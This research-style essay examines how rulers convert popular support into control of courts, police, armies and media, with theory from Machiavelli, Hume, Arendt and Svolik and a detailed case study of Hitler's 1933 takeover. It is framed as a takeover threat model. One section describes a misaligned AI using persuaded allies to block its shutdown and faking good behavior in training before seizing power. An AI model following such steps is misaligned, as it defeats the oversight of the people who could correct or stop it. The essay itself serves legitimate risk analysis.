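# How influence won by persuasion is turned into control of courts, police, armies and media, and how fast an AI could do it

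## What it means to turn persuasion into control by force

Rulers who gain power by persuading people can lose it when those people change their minds, but some stay for decades after most of the country has turned against them. Suppose a president takes office with the support of 60 percent of adults, and a year later only 35 percent still want the president there. For the president to be removed, officials have to hold an election and count the votes honestly, or a court has to rule against the president, or crowds have to fill the capital and the police have to let them, or army officers have to refuse an order. If the election officials, judges, police and army officers all answer to the president, the president can stay in office without majority support.

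*Conversion* means using support won by persuasion to gain control of institutions that can compel people or block a ruler's removal. The *coercive institutions* among them are the police, armed forces, intelligence services and armed militias. Rafael Correa saw the need for conversion soon after he became president of Ecuador with a large popular mandate. He warned that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power", as quoted in Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), and he then set out to gain that power.

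### Persuasion, office and force

In *Power*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) distinguished power over people's bodies, such as imprisoning or killing them, from power through rewards and punishments, such as giving or withholding a job, and power over their opinions. A slightly different division, into persuasion, force and office, works better for following a ruler's fortunes. A ruler holds power by persuasion when people do what the ruler wants because they think the ruler is right, or at least on their side, and this power lasts as long as they think so. A ruler holds power by force when people comply because they expect to be hurt or locked up if they refuse, whatever they believe. A ruler holds power through office when people such as clerks and sergeants carry out orders because the rules entitle whoever holds the post to give them. They will do the same for the next holder.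 Most of Russell's rewards and punishments also come with office, since the holder controls budgets, licences and appointments.

Real rulers mix all three. A ruler needs people to apply force, and cannot hold a gun to every one of them. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about how AI could help someone seize a state, Davidson points out that even after soldiers declare a coup, the rest of the government and the big economic players may refuse to go along. So a ruler still needs consent after conversion, but from a smaller group. Instead of something like a majority of voters, it is the people who staff a few institutions, whom the ruler can appoint, pay and dismiss.

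Russell's excerpts from Greek history include the case of Dionysius of Syracuse, who turned persuasion into control by force. Dionysius stood up in the city's assembly and accused its generals of betraying the city to Carthage. The magistrates fined him, but he kept going because a supporter paid the fines on the spot. His speeches made him tyrant, and he then confiscated the estates of the rich and gave them to his bodyguard. "His popularity soon waned, but not his power," Russell wrote. Russell thought that power normally changes form in this way, and compared it to energy, which passes continually from one form into another.

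Force can also shape opinion. Russell observed that almost every European country in the 1930s still had the religion of its government in the late sixteenth century, mainly because armed forces had backed persecution and propaganda. This complicates any test of whether a ruler could survive losing support, because a ruler who controls enough of what people hear may never lose it.

### Reversibility as a matter of degree

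The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988) that political theory since Plato had asked who should rule, when it should have asked how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Democracies do this by majority vote. Popper thought nobody had yet invented a better procedure, though he did not think majorities were usually right. In Der Spiegel (1987), he had already divided all states into those where people can remove a government without bloodshed and those where they cannot.

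That is hard to improve on as a moral line, but it is too coarse for following how a country gets from one side to the other. *Reversibility* means how fully and how soon those subject to a power can take it back, and how much they must give up to do it. Some of Bermeo's cases show how much it varies. In Ecuador, each of Correa's three elected predecessors left office early, after fierce media criticism, mass protests and decisions by legislators and jurists, so many different people were in a position to reverse their power. In Haiti, soldiers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, and Haitians could not reverse the coup alone. He returned only in 1994, with a costly international intervention. In Fiji, the officer who led the 2006 coup ruled by decree for more than seven years before holding an election. His party won it with 59 percent of the vote, so nobody knows what would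 have happened if he had lost.

### Accountability, and two ways of dismantling it

Political scientists use the term accountability for the checks that make power reversible. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines it as the constraints a government faces in practice because it has to justify its actions and may suffer penalties. Vertical accountability comes from the population, through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as the legislature, the courts and bodies that investigate the executive. Diagonal accountability comes from the media, civil society groups and active citizens. Journalists can expose a minister but cannot dismiss or jail one, so diagonal accountability works only if voters, legislators or judges act on what they learn.

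A leader already in office can remove these checks suddenly or gradually. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) defines a *self-coup* as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader against the institutions that counterbalance the leader, and counts 147 between 1950 and 2022. One of the best known is President Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. In *executive aggrandizement*, which is slower, an elected leader weakens the checks one at a time, mostly by legal means, through referendums, new statutes and friendly majorities. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* also applies the term to interference with the independence of the civil service. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) groups both routes together because in each a leader in office expands their own power, whether by closing a parliament or evading a term limit.

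Opponents can respond more easily to a self-coup than to aggrandizement, because a self-coup is an obvious crime committed on a particular date. Aggrandizement proceeds through separate measures, such as a change to the rules for appointing judges and, some months later, a new media law, each passed by a vote. Bermeo notes that it tends to happen where a majority supporting the leader is already forming, and that the jurists and journalists who object are easy to dismiss as special interests. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman found across sixteen cases that small steps divide and disorient oppositions. These changes make the leader harder to remove, but because the leader makes them while popular, that effect shows only later, if the popularity fades.

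### What each captured institution closes

**Courts.** Judges can remove a ruler directly, by conviction or disqualification, but more often they protect the other ways of removing one by enforcing term limits, striking down unlawful decrees and stopping the government from banning its rivals. A ruler who controls the judges can no longer be removed by law. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister direct power over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months, Bermeo reports, more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

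**Loyal police** can break up marches and strikes and arrest organizers before a march begins. But control has to hold under strain, and it is hard to know in advance whether it will. President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine had interfered with the courts and police and still lost office in February 2014.

**Armed forces.** Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups, define a coup as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the executive. A ruler who captures the armed forces can no longer be removed this way. Nor can the public still rely on officers to refuse to protect a ruler who has lost an election or to fire on a crowd. Losing the possibility of a coup may do a democracy little harm. Bermeo examined twelve coups between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders promised to restore democracy, and rights improved substantially only in Lesotho. Losing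 the officers' refusal is more serious, because every peaceful removal depends on soldiers accepting it.

People learn from newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms what a ruler has done and whether others have changed their minds about the ruler too. Few will risk a protest without knowing that others have. Although the media cannot remove rulers themselves, rulers who control the media weaken every other means of removing them, and may prevent people from changing their minds in the first place. Rulers can gain this control through the media's owners, without censorship. Many Turkish outlets belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013.

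Election bodies are a fifth target. They decide who may stand, who may vote and what the count was, so a ruler who packs them can keep holding elections on schedule while voters lose the power to remove him. Bermeo repeats a diplomat's remark that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day," and most election manipulation now happens long before then.

This list omits the legislature because rulers mostly use it to capture the other institutions. Correa's allies in a newly elected Constitutional Assembly sent Ecuador's Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. By 2013 his party held 73 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits.

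### Four separate claims

The thesis that rulers quickly turn persuasion into lasting control contains four claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

According to the thesis, most rulers and movements that gain power by persuasion go on to capture the institutions that could remove them. Testing this requires counting those that never tried or that tried and failed, which get less coverage in history books. Russell described a common path in which a movement first persuades a minority, then uses force to expose everyone else to its propaganda, and finally wins real belief and no longer needs force. But he also listed movements that did not complete this path. The Society of Friends only ever used persuasion, and the English nonconformists of Cromwell's time took the state but failed to convince the country.

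Conversion is also supposed to be quick. *Conversion time* runs from when a group first holds office or decisive influence to when losing support no longer threatens to remove it. A few months would be fast, as in Germany in 1933. Turkey's ruling party first won in 2002, revised the penal code against journalists in 2004, and reached the Constitutional Court only in 2010. In Russell's account, the Catholic Church spent three centuries on persuasion before it captured the Roman state. The claim about speed could be wrong even if conversion almost always happens.

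Specialists disagree about whether conversion is irreversible. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Corrales* interview, the political scientist Javier Corrales disputes the belief that democratic decline becomes almost irreversible once elected leaders start dismantling checks. Bermeo held that power can be "clawed back" as long as some electoral competition survives. In late 2015, after protests, defeats in local elections and a worsening economy, Correa announced that he would not run in 2017, even though his party was moving to abolish term limits. Irreversibility is also hard to judge while a ruler who has captured the courts remains popular, because nobody has tested whether the capture would hold without that popularity.

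The thesis's final claim is that what holds for human leaders also holds for an AI system with human allies. This could be false even if the first three claims are true of presidents and generals. But an AI might also convert influence into control faster, or more completely, than any person has.

### Misaligned AI and its need for people

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes two ways training can produce one. Developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing while the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In an experiment that showed the second problem, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was usually at the end of a video-game level. When they moved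 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

An AI system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more of its surroundings, so a capable system might seek both, whatever its final goal. It would not need malice to do this or, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses, consciousness. Nor is this certain to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the ability to undermine human control from the propensity to do so, and both have to be present. It adds that a person could supply the intention, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be freer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarizes Cotra's 2022 argument that a model might turn trust into control, by faking good behavior in training to win that trust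 and seizing power once people had deployed it.

Such a system would probably depend on people at first. Bengio and colleagues argue that until robots are as dexterous and as common as human workers, it would need humans to act in the physical world and human industry to supply its electricity and hardware. It could pay, blackmail or persuade people, and in a strict hierarchy persuading the few at the top may be enough, because they direct everyone below. *Persuaded allies* are people who act for an AI's ends because it has convinced, flattered, deceived or bargained with them, whether or not they know they are serving it. These allies, rather than the AI, would hold the offices and give orders to the police. Someone with access to the AI's computers could also switch it off, a kind of removal no president faces. While it still needed people, it would need some of them to prevent this, such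 as a minister who forbids the shutdown, a judge who upholds the ban and guards at the data center who enforce it.

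## Theoretical arguments for and against early conversion

Niccolò Machiavelli thought that people, once persuaded, do not stay persuaded, which would give a ruler a reason to capture courts and police. In *The Prince*, which the Medieval Sourcebook reprints in English, he concluded that armed prophets conquer and unarmed ones come to ruin. His main example was Girolamo Savonarola, a friar who dominated the politics of Florence in the 1490s by preaching and had no soldiers of his own. When the crowds stopped believing him, he had no way to hold them, and Florence executed him in 1498.

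### Machiavelli's argument for arms

The argument in chapter 6 of *The Prince* runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who founds a new political order makes determined enemies of those who did well under the old one.
2. Those who might gain from the new order defend it half-heartedly. They fear its opponents, who have the laws on their side, and they distrust new things until they have long experience of them.
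3. Ordinary people are easy to persuade but hard to keep persuaded.
4. So a time will come when the founder faces determined enemies and has few believers left to help.
5. A founder who cannot compel people at that point loses everything.
6. The founder must therefore be able to force people to comply by the time they stop believing.

This sets a deadline for a founder to act, but it favors speed only if belief fades quickly or at a moment nobody can foresee. Machiavelli asserts the third premise without arguing for it, and he allows an exception in chapter 11, where he says that popes keep their states without defending them because ancient religious custom sustains their rule. So his argument is about new orders, which people have not had time to get used to. The fifth premise also fails for movements that do not try to govern, such as the early Christian Church. Of the armed founders Machiavelli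 names as successful (Moses, Cyrus, Romulus and Theseus), only Cyrus is a well-documented historical figure.

### The people who carry the weapons

A founder with weapons still needs people to carry them. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that the governed always have more force than their governors because there are more of them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who protected him, by their opinion. Hume did not think fear could be the foundation of a ruler's power either. One man can do little by his own strength, so people who fear a tyrant mostly fear what others will do on his orders, and that fear depends on what Hume called the "presumed opinion of others."

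Hume thought a government is held up by the opinions that it is useful, that it has a right to rule and that it protects rightful property. He considered a government very secure when belief in its usefulness prevails among the people generally, "or among those who have the force in their hands." On this account, a government can lose the public's support and survive on the support of those who hold force alone.

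In *On violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. Violence depends on tools, and a few people with enough tools can use it against many. But even a tyrant needs helpers, and a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Arendt argued that a government is always better armed than its people, but only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in the Hungarian revolution. During the French unrest of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle traveled to Germany to see General Massu and won the army's support by making concessions. Arendt remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

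Arendt concluded that violence can destroy power but can never create it. She accepted, however, that violence usually wins a direct clash, and thought Gandhi's methods would have ended in massacre against Stalin or Hitler. She also noted that governments with no real power left have survived for long periods because nobody tested them. So a ruler could stay in office for decades without creating any power in Arendt's sense.

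A ruler who relies on force still has to persuade people, but fewer of them. In a country with 20 million voters, an elected president needs the support of about 10 million. After conversion, the same president needs the obedience of perhaps 100,000 soldiers and police, and above all of the few hundred officers who command them.

A group that small is easier to control, but each member is more dangerous. In chapter 9 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli warned that a hostile people will at worst abandon a prince, while hostile nobles will also rise against him. He thought a prince brought to power by the people was safer than one who depended on nobles, who consider themselves his equals. A ruler who converts gives up some of that safety.

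Arendt allowed one exception to this. Robot soldiers would remove the human factor and might let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. He might then not need to keep anyone persuaded.

### Steps too small or too hidden to resist

The few hundred people who matter after conversion can often see that a ruler is gaining power at their expense, and early on they could still stop him. "And Then There Was One!", a chapter of Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examines how rulers overcome this obstacle. Its main example is Stalin, who began as an obscure associate of more brilliant revolutionaries, gradually defeated his rivals and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his control.

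*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models how a dictator can escape the control of the allies he governs with. They could remove him by a coup. He can use his position to take power at their expense, and they try to deter him by threatening to rebel. But they cannot see everything he does, or why. A new police chief, for example, may be a routine replacement or the start of a purge. Plotters may die if a coup fails, so the allies act only when the evidence looks strong and their chances look good. Each time the dictator takes a little more power without being removed, their chances fall, and they need stronger evidence before acting the next time. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies' threat still restrains the ruler, and established once it no longer does.

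Suppose a coup by the ruler's allies would have a 70 percent chance of success, and they will risk one only if the chance is above 50 percent. The ruler replaces the commander of the palace guard, which lowers the chance to 65 percent. The old commander was about to retire anyway, so the allies don't think the change is worth a coup. After four more appointments like this one, the chance is 45 percent and it is too late for the allies to act, even though no single appointment seemed to justify a coup.

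Small steps work only if the allies are also unsure what each appointment is for. If they knew exactly, they would see where the series was heading and act at 55 percent, and a ruler who expected this would not begin. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), a study that forecast coups and other forced changes of leader, summarizes Svolik's point in similar terms and adds that allies feel much more threatened once the ruler starts eliminating powerful members of the coalition. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parliaments, party committees and similar bodies help allies because regular meetings let them see what the ruler is doing. These bodies restrain the ruler only while the allies could still rebel.

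Svolik's theory concerns dictators and their inner circle. An elected leader also faces judges, journalists and rival parties, and could lose if they all acted together. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) offer a reason why such opponents often don't. In their model, an attacker moves against one target, and a second potential target decides whether to join the fight. Fighting is better than surrendering if both targets fight, but worse if only one does. The second target would join if she knew she was next, so the attacker can defeat them separately only if she is unsure whether the attacker is after only the first target or both.

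Suppose the second target would lose 10 if defeated and 2 by fighting, and that two targets fighting together are defeated three times in ten. She then loses 5 on average by joining the fight (3 from the risk of defeat and 2 from fighting), so she should stay out unless the chance that she is next is above one half. That chance depends on the attacker's losses from making an attack. Call these losses *c*, measured as a share of the biggest prize any single target could offer. In the simplest version of the model, once an attacker who expects no joint resistance has struck the first target, the chance that the second is next is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*). She therefore joins if *c* is one fifth, which makes the chance two in three, but stays out if *c* is one half, which makes it one in three.

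So a costly attack, if it happens at all, can be easier to get away with. In a country where no government has ever purged a court, the first purge looks like a one-off response to unusual judges. Joint resistance can also be stable at these higher costs if everyone expects it from the start. The outcome then depends on what people expect of each other, which is why Che and colleagues emphasize rhetoric. An attacker will insist that the first case is special, and an early victim will try to convince others that it is not. Mátyás Rákosi, who eliminated Hungary's opposition parties one after another, called his method "salami tactics."

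### Soldiers and the side they expect to win

Small steps can bring a ruler to the point of giving an order that officers might refuse. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how officers choose sides at such moments, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They joined the side they thought would win, for their own sake and for their soldiers'. Some earlier writers had instead treated a coup as a battle, which the more skillful side wins, and others as a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

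Singh therefore treats a coup as a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person does best by doing what most of the others do. An officer probably keeps his post if he backs the winning side, whichever side that is, but may face a firing squad if he backs the losing one. So an army can settle on obeying either the government or the rebels, and it can switch when officers change what they expect of each other. Rebels seize the broadcasting station mainly to announce that they have already won. Another review, in Australian Outlook, describes how they bluff officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact."

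During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had stronger forces than Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey and called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

A ruler considering conversion therefore does not need to be popular with officers. Each officer only has to expect the others to obey, much as Hume said of a tyrant's frightened subjects. A newly elected leader with a large majority has to do almost nothing to create this expectation. Two years later, if support is falling and crowds have gathered outside the ministry, an officer who receives a doubtful order has more reason to wonder whether other officers will obey. For the same reason, a ruler who looks completely secure can fall within days if something persuades officers that the others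 are about to stop obeying.

Orbach, a historian of coups, thinks Singh dismisses belief too quickly. In July 1944 the plotters against Hitler assured officers that the whole army had joined them, but both sides assumed German soldiers would not turn on Hitler while he was alive. In February 1936 undecided Japanese officers were starting to think a rebellion in Tokyo would succeed, until the emperor ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters took a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the dataset leaves out every coup before 1950.

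These are good objections to the claim that belief does not matter, but they fit the coordination game quite well. Officers in Berlin and Tokyo could predict what other officers would do because they knew what those officers believed. This is partly why devoted followers are useful to a ruler, and a ruler has most of them before conversion.

### Reasons to convert early

Cesare Borgia shows how a ruler can run out of time. The son of Pope Alexander VI, he conquered the Romagna, in northern Italy, with French help and troops belonging to the Orsini family. The Orsini fought so reluctantly at Bologna that he decided to stop depending on other people's soldiers. He hired away the followers of Rome's two great factions within a few months, then lured the Orsini leaders to Sinigaglia at the end of 1502 and had them killed. But his position still depended on his father, who died in August 1503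 while Borgia was dangerously ill. Only the Romagna was secure by then, and he soon lost everything. Machiavelli admired him anyway and thought he had been close to holding power on his own. Machiavelli advised anyone who rises suddenly to start laying foundations at once.

Borgia's support had a single, visible weak point, but popular support can usually be lost in several ways, such as through a recession, a scandal or a lost war. Because nobody knows which will come first or when, whoever has that support has a reason to convert it into control early.

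A new ruler's opponents may also be too busy fighting each other to resist. In the *Discourses* (Standard Ebooks edition), Machiavelli describes how Rome gave unrestricted power to the decemvirs, a board of ten men, in the fifth century BC. The nobles accepted the board to get rid of the tribunes, who protected the common people, and the common people accepted it to get rid of the consuls. Opponents like these may unite later, once they have all suffered under the same ruler.

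Fear of prosecution can also motivate conversion. A president who has taken bribes or jailed a rival on false charges may face trial under the next government, and can avoid it only by staying in office or making sure friendly judges hear the case. This gives a ruler a stronger reason to finish a conversion than to begin one, since the first illegal steps create much of the danger. A credible promise of immunity would weaken that reason, though a ruler who has broken many promises may not trust one made by others.

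Machiavelli also argued, in chapter 8 of *The Prince*, that a ruler should inflict all his injuries at once, because people who keep suffering new ones never feel safe and so can't be won over with benefits. His example was Agathocles of Syracuse, who called the senate and people to an assembly and had his soldiers kill all the senators and the richest citizens. Agathocles already had an army, and the advice is much less useful to a ruler without one.

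### Reasons to wait

Machiavelli criticized Appius Claudius, the leading decemvir, for moving too fast. Appius had won over the common people by posing as their friend, then became openly cruel so suddenly that everyone saw he had been pretending. In the next chapter of the *Discourses* (also in the Standard Ebooks edition), Machiavelli advises a man in this position to change "by slow degrees," so that he gains new friends before he loses the old ones. The model of Che and colleagues gives a second reason to move slowly. Uncertainty about who will be attacked keeps a leader's potential targets from uniting. If he closes the parliament, the courts and the newspapers on the same day, they all know they are targets and resist together.

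Armed helpers may also turn on the ruler who armed them. The people of Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He beat the Venetians at Caravaggio, then allied with them and conquered Milan. The mamluks of Hume's example had killed a sultan in 1250 and taken Egypt. An ally strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to replace him, which the political scientist Jack Paine calls the "threat-enhancing effect" of sharing power. An AI that relied on armed human allies would run the same risk.

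A popular ruler may also have little to gain from early conversion. A leader with 60 percent support can win elections honestly, and might lose some of that support by visibly packing the army with friends. But popularity is a poor guide to loyalty in a crisis. Machiavelli wrote that in quiet times, "when death is far distant," a prince's citizens "all wish to die for him." He thought that princes whom the citizens had raised to power were in danger when they moved from limited to absolute rule, especially if they governed through magistrates who could defy them. They could attempt the move only once, and they could not learn beforehand who would stay loyal.

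### What each theory predicts about timing

| Theory | Whose support or inaction the ruler needs | Predicted timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli, chapter 6 | The public, until the ruler has arms | Before belief fades, and sooner where support is volatile | New rulers without loyal forces who outlast the loss of public support |
| Hume and Arendt | Those who carry the weapons, at all times | No set date, but the ruler must win over the forces before giving orders that need them | Rulers who survive after most of their forces stop obeying |
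| Svolik | Allies who could stage a coup | Gradual, with the danger to the ruler falling as the steps add up | Coups that succeed as often against entrenched rulers as against new ones |
| Che and colleagues | Targets the ruler has not yet attacked | One target at a time, starting with the easiest to present as a special case | Targets who know they are next, could resist together and still stay out |
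| Singh | Officers who expect other officers to obey | Sudden, at a moment when the ruler looks certain to win | Officers who usually back the side they prefer over the likely winner |

The predictions differ mainly because each theory concerns a different set of people who could stop the ruler. If allies or opponents could still defeat the ruler by acting together, the ruler has to go slowly and hide the purpose of each step. Once they no longer could, or once officers take the ruler's victory for granted, waiting gains the ruler little and risks letting support fade. So a ruler who starts weak should begin slowly and finish fast. A ruler who arrives with a private militia, or who takes office in an emergency that makes harsh measures look like a special case, could skip most of the slow part.

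Theory cannot settle whether conversion is usually quick, because that depends on how often rulers start in the stronger position. The theories can also explain almost any speed after the event, so they are worth testing only against facts that observers could have known beforehand, such as who commanded the army when the ruler took office and whether the opposition parties were still fighting each other.

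## Case studies of fast conversion: Germany 1933–34 and El Salvador 2019–25

Adolf Hitler needed 53 days as chancellor of Germany to free his government from parliament, and about eighteen months to gain personal command of the army. He had a private militia and an emergency, which let a ruler skip most of the slow part of conversion. Nayib Bukele, who became president of El Salvador in 2019, had no militia, but he had far more public support than Hitler and kept it. His case helps show whether a leader captures courts and prosecutors even when most voters don't want to remove him.

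### A chancellor without a majority

Hitler's Nazi Party never won a majority in a free election. In July 1932 it took 37.4 percent of the vote and became the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament. In November it lost two million votes and fell to 33.1 percent, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. The historian Timothy Ryback (2025) writes in *How Hitler Dismantled a Democracy in 53 Days* that by December the movement was bankrupt and Hitler was talking of suicide.

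A few conservatives then rescued him. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, formed a coalition with Alfred Hugenberg's German Nationalists and won over the elderly president, Paul von Hindenburg, who appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, and Papen and Hugenberg thought they had Hitler under control. Peter Fritzsche argues in *Hitler's First Hundred Days* that the Nazi party's decline made the conservatives hurry. They wanted an authoritarian state, and if the Nazis collapsed, they would lack the popular support to hold back the left. Hitler had persuaded about a third of the voters, and he needed only a handful of powerful men to turn that support into office.

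Street violence accompanied the persuasion from the start. The SA, the party's militia, attacked its opponents throughout the July 1932 campaign and continued after the vote. Fritzsche thinks the violence of 1933 also won supporters. SA men humiliated Communists, Social Democrats and Jews in public, which made the victims look weak and turned amused onlookers into accomplices.

### The German timetable

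| Date | What fell | Legal instrument | What could still have prevented it the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | The chancellorship | Appointment by the president | Hindenburg, who could have chosen someone else |
| 4 February | Freedom of the press and of public meetings | Presidential emergency decree | Hindenburg's refusal to sign |
| 17–22 February | The Prussian police | Orders from the acting interior minister | Papen, who was in charge of Prussia |
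| 28 February | Judges' power to free political prisoners | Reichstag Fire Decree | Hindenburg's refusal to sign |
| After the election of 5 March | State governments outside Prussia | Article 2 of the same decree | State ministers with their own police |
| 23 March | The Reichstag | Enabling Act, a constitutional amendment | The votes of the Catholic Centre Party |
| 7 April | The civil service | Law made by the cabinet alone | Hindenburg's objection |
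| 2 May | The trade unions | None: Nazi squads occupied their offices | A general strike |
| 21 June to 14 July | Rival parties | Interior minister's order, then a cabinet law | Hindenburg and the army |
| 30 June to 2 July 1934 | The leaders of the SA | None until a cabinet law of 3 July approved the killings | Martial law under Hindenburg, or a rising by the SA |
| 2 August 1934 | The presidency and the armed forces | Cabinet law merging two offices, and a new oath | Hindenburg, who died that morning |

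### Police before the election, courts after the fire

On his first day as chancellor, Hitler told his cabinet that he wanted a law letting the government make laws without the Reichstag. Such a law needed a two-thirds majority there, and the Social Democrats and Communists together held 221 of the 584 seats, enough to block it. Hitler considered banning the Communists but feared a general strike. He also asked whether the army could put down unrest. The defense minister, General Werner von Blomberg, answered that soldiers were trained to see only a foreign enemy as their opponent. So Hitler chose new elections, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February.

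The constitution let the president rule by emergency decree, but it also let the Reichstag cancel any such decree. The dissolution removed this check for almost seven weeks.

Hitler's government used the first of these decrees on 4 February to restrict newspapers and let the police ban meetings and marches. The government closed 171 of the 190 Social Democratic newspapers, according to *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days* (2026), Jacob Heilbrunn's Jerusalem Strategic Tribune review of Ryback's later book. Heilbrunn gives the date of the decree as 6 February, but the decree itself is dated 4 February.

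Control of the police mattered more. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazis in the cabinet, became acting interior minister of Prussia, which had almost three fifths of Germany's population. The post put him in charge of the Prussian police, the country's largest security force after the army. Papen had made the force easy to take over in July 1932, when he was chancellor and used an emergency decree to depose Prussia's elected government. As a result, Göring did not have to answer to a Prussian parliament.

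Göring replaced 24 of Prussia's 35 police commissioners. On 17 February, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he ordered policemen to work with the Nazi militias. He promised not to punish officers who shot Communists and warned that he might discipline those who failed to shoot. On 22 February, 23 days after Hitler took office, the government began to enroll members of the SA, the SS (a second Nazi militia) and a nationalist veterans' league as auxiliary police, 50,000 of them in Prussia alone. These men could now arrest the opponents they had fought in the streets. Göring needed no vote for any of this, because a minister can give orders to his own department.

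Hitler's position was still far from secure. Early in February some 200,000 Social Democrats rallied in Berlin, about ten times as many as had marched by torchlight on the night of his appointment. Hindenburg had gone through three chancellors in eight months, and on 25 February the Social Democratic paper *Forward* ran an article about Hitler's prospects headlined "How Long?"

The courts were also still working. According to Stadtarchiv Göttingen's *Schutzhaft*, the decree of 4 February let the police hold someone for up to three months, but only on suspicion of a crime, and the prisoner could appeal to a local judge. Ryback writes that when Göring's police arrested opponents in February, the courts always ordered their release.

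A fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building on the evening of 27 February. The police caught a young Dutch man, Marinus van der Lubbe, at the scene, and the government blamed a Communist conspiracy. Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day. The text, reprinted in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Reichstag Fire Decree*, suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice," including those protecting personal liberty, free expression, assembly and the privacy of the mail. Article 2 let the national government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. In cabinet, Papen worried that Bavaria and other southern states would resist, but his colleagues changed only one word.

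On 1 March the same police were pursuing the same people as on 26 February, but judges could no longer release those arrested. In Prussia the authorities put about 25,000 people into "protective custody" during March and April, according to Birkbeck's *Mass arrests in 1933*. This is the clearest evidence in the German case that the order in which institutions are captured matters. Control of the courts as well as the police let Göring keep his opponents locked up through an election campaign and a vote in parliament, rather than just harass them.

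### The Enabling Act

The Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote in the election of 5 March 1933. They had controlled the police and harassed the opposition press for weeks, but still could not persuade or frighten half the voters into choosing them. Their coalition partners won another 8 percent, which gave the coalition a majority of about 52 percent. The Social Democrats lost only one seat, despite the arrests and newspaper closures.

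In Fritzsche's account, the government silenced its opponents within about five weeks but needed several more months to win willing support from a clear majority. If he is right, much of the persuading came after Hitler captured Germany's institutions. He had persuaded a third of the voters before then, and he used the institutions to win over or silence the rest.

Hitler's coalition had a 52 percent majority, which Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, pointed out in the Reichstag was enough to govern lawfully. But Hitler still depended on Hugenberg's deputies for that majority and on Hindenburg's signature for decrees. The Enabling Act would let the cabinet make laws without either, including laws that departed from the constitution.

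Hitler still needed a two-thirds majority in parliament to pass the Enabling Act. The government annulled the Communists' 81 seats three days after the election, according to the German parliament's research service in *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014). Ryback writes that Hitler banned the party a week earlier, under the fire decree, but Communist candidates stayed on the ballot. Even without the Communists, the coalition was 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*. So Hitler and his interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, bargained with the Centre Party, making promises that they mostly broke. The Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* lists these promises, which included preserving the states, the rights of the churches and basic civil liberties, and creating a committee to supervise the new laws.

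The Reichstag passed the act on 23 March by 444 votes to 94. (Ryback's essay gives 441, but the parliament's publications agree on 444.) Only Social Democrats voted against it. The 81 Communists were missing, as were 26 of the 120 Social Democrats, most of them in custody or in hiding. If all 647 elected deputies had attended and every missing one had voted no, 444 votes would still have been 68.6 percent. The act therefore passed because the Centre and the smaller parties voted for it, in a hall full of SA and SS men, and the arrests did not directly decide the count.

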